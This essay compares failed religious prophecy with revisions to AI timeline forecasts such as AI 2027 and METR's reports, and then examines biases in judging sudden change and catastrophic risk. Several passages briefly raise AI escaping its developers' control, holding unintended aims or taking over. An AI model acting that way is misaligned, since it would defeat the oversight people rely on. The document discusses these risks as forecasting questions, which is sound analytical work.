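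Missed tornadoes also reduced trust in the National Weather Service, according to a study that Lim and colleagues summarise. Forecasters can avoid false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they warn, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they have done so. Their skill has not changed, so they also miss more storms. In signal detection theory, they have raised their threshold without improving their discrimination. Simmons and Sutter doubted that raising or lowering the threshold could reduce casualties, because the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warning.

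### What believers did when the flood did not come

Religious believers who claim a revelation about the end of the world have more at stake when the date passes than an agency does when a tornado warning proves false. For decades, the standard account of how such believers respond came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

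No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her followers now believed more firmly than ever, and a group that had avoided publicity began to seek out newspapers and converts. The psychologists had predicted this. In Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict, and they try to reduce it. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot easily admit that it was false, but he can explain the failure away, and his belief will seem more reasonable if other people come to share it.

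Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed, and concluded that its central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the expected flood. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's most important follower, sent a letter about the prophecy to editors in August 1954. The book says that apparently none of them published it, but a UFO magazine printed it in September and a second letter in October. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken, a co-author of the book, noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

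The book also treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman, which the book describes as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book describes as an example of the group's new energy.

The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Its members regarded Riecken, one of the researchers, as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out of the house. Laughead followed and told him passionately that he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and declared that his own doubts had gone. Martin then brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood, so this famous rationalisation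 was partly a response to one of the psychologists. Another observer claimed to have dreamed of being rescued from a flood, and later faked messages from space for a member she disliked.

The group dissolved afterwards. Martin taught for decades under another name, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prediction or the message that replaced it. Kelly found no sign that Laughead or his wife Lillian tried to spread either one, though both kept writing or speaking about aliens.

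Kelly's case against the book is strong, but saying that Martin "recanted" goes a little too far. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Both gave up the literal prediction, but they reinterpreted it so that it was not simply wrong, which is a common way of rescuing a prophecy. Kelly also accepts that members kept to the new message for some days, and that Martin and the Laugheads never stopped believing in messages from space.

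The evidence still supports the modest claim that some people explain a failed prophecy away, at least for a while, and keep the wider beliefs that led them to it. There is little support left for the idea that failure makes them recruit harder. Kelly points out that a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group did not find this, and that two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates harmed recruitment. The Witnesses survived as an organisation, but Kelly thinks scholars have overestimated how often groups survive, since those that dissolved are harder to find. An influential 1985 review listed five groups that had outlived a failed prophecy, but two had broken up immediately, one had lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dissonance theory is a separate matter, because it does not rest on this one case.

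A prophecy is easier to protect if it has no date, because it cannot fail on any particular day. Within two years, Martin was telling an Arizona newspaper that no one could know the hour of a cataclysm.

### The changing dates of one AI forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published dates and changed them several times. In the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues released in April 2025, AI takes over most of a leading company's research by mid-2027, followed by a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence by the end of the year. In January 2026, after misleading press reports about their changing forecasts, members of the project said they had never been confident of 2027, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. A scenario has to give each event one date, even if its writers think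 many others are possible. But they chose to put 2027 in the title, and readers are likely to remember it.

| Published | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario with superintelligence by the end of 2027 | |
| December 2025 | AI automates coding fully 3–5 years later than in the previous model | Later |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for that milestone goes from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Earlier |
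| August 2026 | Little change | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is likely in 2027 | Earlier |

The rows do not all describe the same achievement, so the table shows the direction of each change better than its size. (A median is the date that a forecaster thinks the event is as likely to precede as to follow.)

The reasons a forecast moved are more informative than the new dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates largely because the team had come to expect a smaller speedup in AI research before AI could do all the coding. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measures they could quantify was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the events that the AI 2027 scenario had placed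 in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In the spring the dates began to move back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opened by reminding readers that the team had promised to update "in both directions". In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their usual method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on the length of coding tasks AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. They added a method based on how much AI was already speeding up software engineers.

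The big change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models has risen about 29 points a year since October 2025 instead of 15, or 1.9 times as fast. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance.

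That is a good reason to change a forecast, if the figure is right. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. At 1.1, the same calculation would give a speed-up from AI of only 1.08. METR called the 80% a guess. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

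Other people also moved their dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6–12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Since they were responding to the same METR report, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be. Many others were sceptical.

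### Revising a forecast or rescuing a prophecy

Forecasters have to change their dates when the evidence changes. A sceptic could still say that they are doing what prophets have always done, announcing a new date when the old one gets close. There are ways to tell an honest revision from one made to protect a failing prediction.

A missed date is easier to weigh if the forecaster gave a probability. Suppose that Lifland and colleagues give AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of their range, and that a sceptic gives it 5%. If it does not arrive by then, the likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by 1.9 (95% against 50%). If it does, the ratio favours the team by 10 (50% against 5%). One missed date should therefore reduce the team's credibility only a little. Five such misses, if they were independent, would favour the sceptic by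 about 25, so even a cautious forecaster should lose credibility after repeated misses. Martin's followers, who were preparing passwords and removing the metal from their clothes, were so certain that a single miss ought to have been enough to discredit their prediction.

It also helps if a forecaster gave reasons beforehand, because other people can then check whether a later revision follows from them. The AI Futures Project passes this test fairly well. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, largely because it expected less of a speed-up from AI, and in November 2026 it moved them earlier because METR had reported a large one. A reader of the December forecast could have predicted how the team would react to such a report. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant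 AI that could complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, half the time. By August this had not happened, and Greenblatt judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than in the past.

Honest revisions should go both ways. A forecaster who expects to prefer a later date next year should move to it now, so one who uses evidence properly cannot know in advance which way the next revision will go. A prophet who only ever postpones the end fails this test. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later once and then earlier three times. The three consecutive earlier moves might mean that it reacted too slowly to each new piece of evidence. That would fit the finding of Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that most recent forecasts expected slower progress than occurred.

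A forecast can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Dates that move several years later and then most of the way back within twelve months were never very precise, and a listener should expect the new ones to move too. The authors say they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if 2027 passes without the predicted AI, they could say the warning worked. This is uncomfortably close to Martin's message that the group's light had prevented the flood. But Lifland and colleagues stated the condition in advance, and outsiders can check whether companies have slowed down and by how much. A six-week delay such as Anthropic's could not explain an error of several years.

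Such care does not necessarily make people listen. The day after the November forecast, the writer Alex Wennerberg published *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Wennerberg (2026) accepts that researchers who issue such warnings are sincere but finds their tone baffling. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, for example, had put the chance that AI would end normal life within a year at perhaps 20%, in a long post full of qualifications. Wennerberg thinks most people who believed something like that would be frantic and "wouldn't be making pretty charts about it".

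This is one writer's impression, and it doesn't show how common the reaction is. If it is common, the charts and qualifications that make AI forecasts easier to check also make many listeners doubt that the forecasters believe them. Listeners who judge sincerity by visible fear would have found the people in Martin's living room more sincere than the forecasters.

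## Claims of a sudden break with the past

A claim that there will be a sudden break with the past is harder to judge than a predicted date, which listeners can check by waiting. The claim implies that ordinary experience is a poor guide, but listeners have little else to go on, so they tend to fall back on rough habits of judgement. Several of these habits make people too quick to dismiss a real break, and at least one makes an imagined break seem more likely than it is.

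### Growth that people underestimate

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked them to guess intuitively what the index would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

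A follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gives the 1975 result as a formula. If a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so with α = 1 and β = 0.2, people would multiply by about 1.22 a year and reach roughly 400 instead of 22,000.

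Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudge exponential change much less when the numbers decrease, although only about a quarter of the people who saw numbers met the statistical standard. A listener might therefore grasp "the cost of this task halves every year" more easily than "the same money buys twice as many tasks".

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth to explain why the public dismisses scenarios such as *AI 2027* as unrealistic. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI progress is exponential and will stay so, which many sceptics deny. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) points out that most real growth eventually runs into some limit, so someone who expects a steep curve to flatten may be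 thinking about that limit rather than underestimating the growth.

So far, though, people who forecast AI have mostly erred on the low side, as Todd found. Even specialists do this. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR revisits predictions for 2026 made on 14 January. About a month later, the software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

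### Events that seem too strange to happen

*Normalcy bias* is the tendency to underestimate how likely or disruptive a disaster would be because life has been normal so far. In a 2008 chapter on biases and global risks, Yudkowsky gave the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer, so people nearby feel safe and take fewer precautions. The floods that still happen then do so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. The residents' experience was accurate but included only small floods.

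The habit of expecting a normal day is hard to break because the expectation is nearly always right. The psychologists Omer and Alon (1994) also warned disaster planners about the opposite error of underestimating how well people will function after a disaster, which they called *abnormalcy bias*. Someone who imagines that rapid change would make society collapse may be making this mistake.

Yudkowsky's *absurdity heuristic* is the related habit of treating whatever sounds absurd as improbable. It works well most of the time, and it let people dismiss Dorothy Martin's flying saucers correctly with little effort. But a claim sounds absurd when it is far from what the listener is used to, which is only loosely related to whether anything exists that could cause the claimed event. Experts can make this mistake too. The research group Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some problems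 on its hardest mathematics test for decades, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. AI had solved every one of them about fourteen months after the test came out.

### Why a detailed story sounds likely

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that year, drowning more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that year, causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The first group's average estimate was 2.2% and the second group's was 3.1%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because any flood that fits the second description also fits the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction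 fallacy*.

Professional forecasters also made this error. Those asked only about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union put its chance at 0.14%, while those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break put the chance of both happening at 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the scenario easier to imagine.

Adding a detail to a scenario multiplies the scenario's probability by the chance that the detail is true given the rest. This lowers the probability unless the detail is certain, in which case the probability stays the same. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Five more such steps bring it down to about 11%.

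*AI 2027* is full of specific details. In February 2027, for example, Chinese spies steal the files of a leading American company's best AI. The chance that the whole scenario happens as written is practically zero, and a reader who finds it convincing may be persuaded partly by the plot. The broad forecast that AI will soon outperform the best human researchers does not depend on the theft, because its probability is the sum over every path to that outcome, including paths nobody has written down.

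Critics can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later stages should go up. Likewise, somebody who gives each of the five premises of the AI risk argument 50% and multiplies them to get 3% needs to estimate each premise's chance assuming the earlier ones are true. For instance, if companies did build AI better than people at most intellectual work, their competitors would have more reason to deploy their own.

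Readers can also learn from a vivid scenario. Someone who had never thought of earthquakes as a cause of floods may reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of any flood after reading about a flood caused by an earthquake. They would be mistaken to raise their estimate only for the detailed scenario.

### The case for a self-reinforcing acceleration

These biases don't show whether a break is coming. The case for one rests on what AI researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg distinguished between progress within history and an event that breaks into it from outside. Good's mechanism is progress within history, even if the result is abrupt.

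Better AI does research faster, but each further improvement is usually harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the first effect outweighs the second. In a simplified model with invented figures, AI does all the research, its research speed doubles whenever its ability doubles, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and the total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

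No real process could go through infinitely many doublings in four years, so something outside the model would have to stop the doublings. Limited computing power is an obvious candidate, since researchers also need to run experiments. But even four or five doublings in quick succession would be a break with the past. In a July 2026 piece listed among METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examine whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

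The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is the near-doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, although EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found no decisive evidence that AI caused it. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, so Anthropic may have had the same one-off speed-up a year later. If AI were speeding up its own development, one would expect OpenAI's pace to have doubled again, but nostalgebraist sees each company speeding up only once.

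### The case for gradual change

The best-known case against an abrupt break is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which they find in both utopian and dystopian visions.

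Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that inventions take a long time to have their effects. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous and rules are strict.

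Their later writing keeps this argument but makes its limits clearer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he said, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce an organisation that will study, among other things, how likely recursive self-improvement is. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

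The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Both take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they disagree about how much change would still have to wait for people. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that everything depends on whether AI can come to do whatever a human can, including manage other AIs. If it can, AI could also do much of the slow work of reorganising a company. But a hospital board or a parliament might still refuse to hand over its decisions, however capable the AI was.

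Slow adoption is a better argument about jobs than about loss of control. If an AI escaped its developers' control inside the company that built it, the danger would depend more on what it could do from there without people's cooperation than on whether hospitals had bought it yet. The history of electric motors is little help in judging what an AI could do without that cooperation.

Data from OpenAI and Google about their own work give the gradualists some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these data with forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. At an 80% success rate, lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The lengths forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times either company's figure.

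METR has found a similar gap between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that call for judgement. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Good judgement about what to try next is a large part of research, so while this weakness lasts, it would slow a self-reinforcing process.

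### What the 2026 measurements show

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, a measure of the company's progress since 2022 that outsiders had not seen before. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so a lower loss is better.

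Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times as fast.

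Two indexes that combine results from many tests of ability show no break at the same point as this apparent discontinuity. Models with similar loss can also differ in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss does not depend on this stage at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that the curve's shape comes from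 the way OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

The bend may also have an ordinary cause. The commenter gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The model it finished around March 2026 then used two years of research at once, along with spare computing power. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again when the backlog runs out. A continued steep fall would be better evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

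Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the Epoch AI test that people had expected to last for decades, show progress in ability more directly. Mathematicians wrote its 50 original problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist days to solve. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text to work out each answer, according to the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes probably helped the later models somewhat, but they cannot explain most of a rise this large.

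It is less clear that the rise was a break in the trend. If the odds of solving a typical problem had grown by the same factor, about 1.6, every month, the score would have risen from 5% to 27% in the first four months, to 73% in the next four or so, and to 97.6% in the remaining six. Steady improvement would therefore look like a sudden leap in the middle. Now that the score is close to 100%, the test cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

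Task lengths are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. So smooth exponential growth in task length does not necessarily mean that ability is growing smoothly.

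Harder tests can measure further improvement. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AIs 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none, with a budget of $300 a problem and no human guidance. AI had solved famous open problems by then, but companies rarely report how many others it failed to solve, so a fixed list gives a better idea of its success rate.

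These results show that AI improved very quickly in 2026, at least where a computer can check the answer, and they make it harder to dismiss near dates without consideration. They are weak evidence about danger, because a mathematics score does not show whether an AI has the aims its developers intended, or whether people could stop one that does not. An optimist could accept every figure above and conclude that a golden age is close. Speed does affect the danger indirectly, because faster improvement leaves developers less time to fix a fault before the next model arrives.

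### The familiar story that life goes on

The writer Holden Karnofsky argued in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021) that expecting little to change is not a safe default, although many people treat it as one and ask for proof only from those who expect a break. If humanity ever spreads through the galaxy, even 100,000 years from now, people today are living in the tiny first fraction of its history. If it never does, something will permanently stop a civilisation that has only just begun to develop the technology, which in his view is also a strange thing to believe.

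In *This Can't Go On*, from the same year, Karnofsky applied the point to economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at the rate people now consider normal must therefore eventually end.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects a break with the past just because it sounds absurd, but it does not show that a break is near. If growth were equally likely to end in any of those 82 centuries, the chance for this one would be about 1.2%. Anyone who claims a much higher chance, including Karnofsky, needs separate evidence about AI.

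"Things will continue as normal" is also a familiar story, and people can accept it as uncritically as a prophecy. Watters (2026) observes in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI "normal" is itself a rhetorical move. Narayanan and Kapoor define the word carefully, but a reader who sees only their title may take it to mean there is nothing to worry about. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That may accurately describe how people use AI even if progress inside a few companies is very abnormal.

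A sceptic who expects continuity should say which trend will continue and what evidence would show that it hasn't. Narayanan did so when he said that recursive self-improvement could make his framework wrong. Someone who says only that every generation fears its new machines and then gets used to them has given a reason to start from a low probability of a sudden break, but has not yet said anything about AI in particular.

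## Total stakes, fear and neglected probabilities

Someone who thinks a sudden break is unlikely may still want to prepare for one, because so much could be lost. The usual way to decide how much preparation is worthwhile is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability. A claim that everything is at stake can distort how listeners judge both. They may think so hard about the outcome that they forget how unlikely it is, or they may not feel that losing everything is much worse than losing a great deal.

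### Small chances of frightening harms

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) used the title phrase to name a habit of people feeling strong emotion. They focus on how bad an outcome would be, and its probability affects them much less than it should.

Sunstein's clearest evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. For some people the experiment carried a chance of a $20 penalty, and for others a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10. So when the probability rose 99-fold, the median payment rose 18-fold for the penalty but only about 1.4-fold for the shock.

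*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) attributes this to mental images. A person who imagines a shock pictures much the same thing whether its chance is 1% or 99%. In laboratory studies with a countdown to a real shock, people's heart rate and skin responses depended on how strong a shock they expected, but not on its probability unless that was zero.

A related result did not replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee also had 40 people choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. About two thirds chose the money when they were sure to get whatever they chose, but about two thirds chose the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, a paper that compares an AI's survey answers with people's, reports a replication with about 3,500 people in each group. The kiss was chosen by 51% when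 it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records this as a failure because the small difference was in the opposite direction from the original. The replication did not include the shock.

The shock result might also arise because people can easily work out 1% of $20 but have no obvious way to work out 1% of a shock. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested this with 82 students, who first said how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as fever or memory loss. The students then chose between medicines with different chances of these side effects, and between matching gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named. They made the same choice in only 55% of cases. Printing a student's own price beside each side effect did not help. More students seemed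 to follow the *minimax rule* when choosing medicines than when choosing gambles, picking the option with the least bad worst outcome and ignoring the probabilities.

Anyone who applied this rule to AI would want to stop its development if there were any chance of permanently losing control of it. But a world without advanced AI could still end in nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If the worst outcome is about equally bad either way, the rule gives no reason to prefer stopping development or continuing it.

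These experiments changed the outcome itself, whereas Sunstein came closer to testing wording alone. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water, and told some of them that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Probability neglect predicts this smaller increase, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gruesome wording also raised the average payment from about $130 to $188, which was not significant either.

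Sunstein also describes a study in which people who read about nuclear waste felt far more threatened than people who read about radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The difference was about as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by 4,000. If people react more strongly to dangers that somebody has created, they will probably react that way to dangers created by AI companies. In another study, people read one alarming and one reassuring account of a risk, one from government and the other from industry. They gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever source it came from. People who hear AI experts disagree might also give more weight to the more alarming view.

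People can also neglect a probability by treating it as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Yet someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years would have about a 1% chance of dying in one.

Sunstein allows one exception. When nobody can assign a probability, it may be sensible to focus on the worst outcome. People do give probabilities for losing control of AI, but they base them on judgement rather than a record of past cases, so it is debatable whether the exception applies.

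### Why extinction may not seem uniquely bad

It is easy to imagine an electric shock and almost impossible to imagine eight billion deaths. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how people judge a loss on that scale, using a question adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes:

- no catastrophe;
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of people;
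- a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Most people agree that no catastrophe is the best outcome and 100% dead is the worst. Parfit thought that going from 80% dead to 100% was much worse than going from no catastrophe to 80%, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Schubert and colleagues put this question and variations on it to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table shows how many of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order found the last step worse.

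| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if humanity survives, its future will be a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The majority's answer to the basic question is not necessarily a mistake. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so it is worse for anyone who cares only about people now alive. But a brief reminder about the long-term consequences roughly doubled the minority, so many people had probably not considered them. People also seem to have been thinking mainly about the victims, since more of them found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. (The smaller rise for sterility among Americans was not significant.)

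Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. This difference could cause a good deal of misunderstanding about AI. When a speaker who thinks like Parfit says "it could kill everyone", they mean a uniquely bad outcome. Many listeners will take it to mean a very large disaster, and may find the speaker's urgency excessive even if they accept every factual claim.

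More recent surveys confirm that most people do not put extinction first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for the chance of human extinction this century, and the median answer was 5%. Taken literally, that is an expected loss of about 400 million lives. But the median respondent said preventing extinction should be society's highest priority only if the chance were at least 30%. In China, the two figures were 15% and 40%.

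When the surveyors asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group of Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. A warning that mentions only extinction may therefore win agreement that disappears once people have to trade it off against other priorities.

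Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. They asked some people to consider a risk to a city of a million before considering a risk to everyone. This lowered the median probability at which people said extinction should come first, from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. A 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change that division either. Those who took the lesson did give lower estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5% instead of 12%.

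So most people do not lose their sense of proportion when told that everything is at stake. If anything, they give extinction rather little weight by their own figures, though they may have good reasons, such as a duty to people who are suffering now or doubts that spending more would help.

### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

Some people make the opposite mistake and give the size of the stake too much weight. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives. Suppose that a research project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Its expected benefit, the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them, would be:

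10^16 × 10^−9 = 10^7

An expected benefit of ten million lives would make the project ten times as valuable as a vaccination programme certain to save a million people. But if the project reduced the risk by only one in 100 billion, the expected benefit would be 100,000 lives and the vaccines would be the better choice. Nobody can measure differences this small, or even rule out that the project would make extinction slightly more likely.

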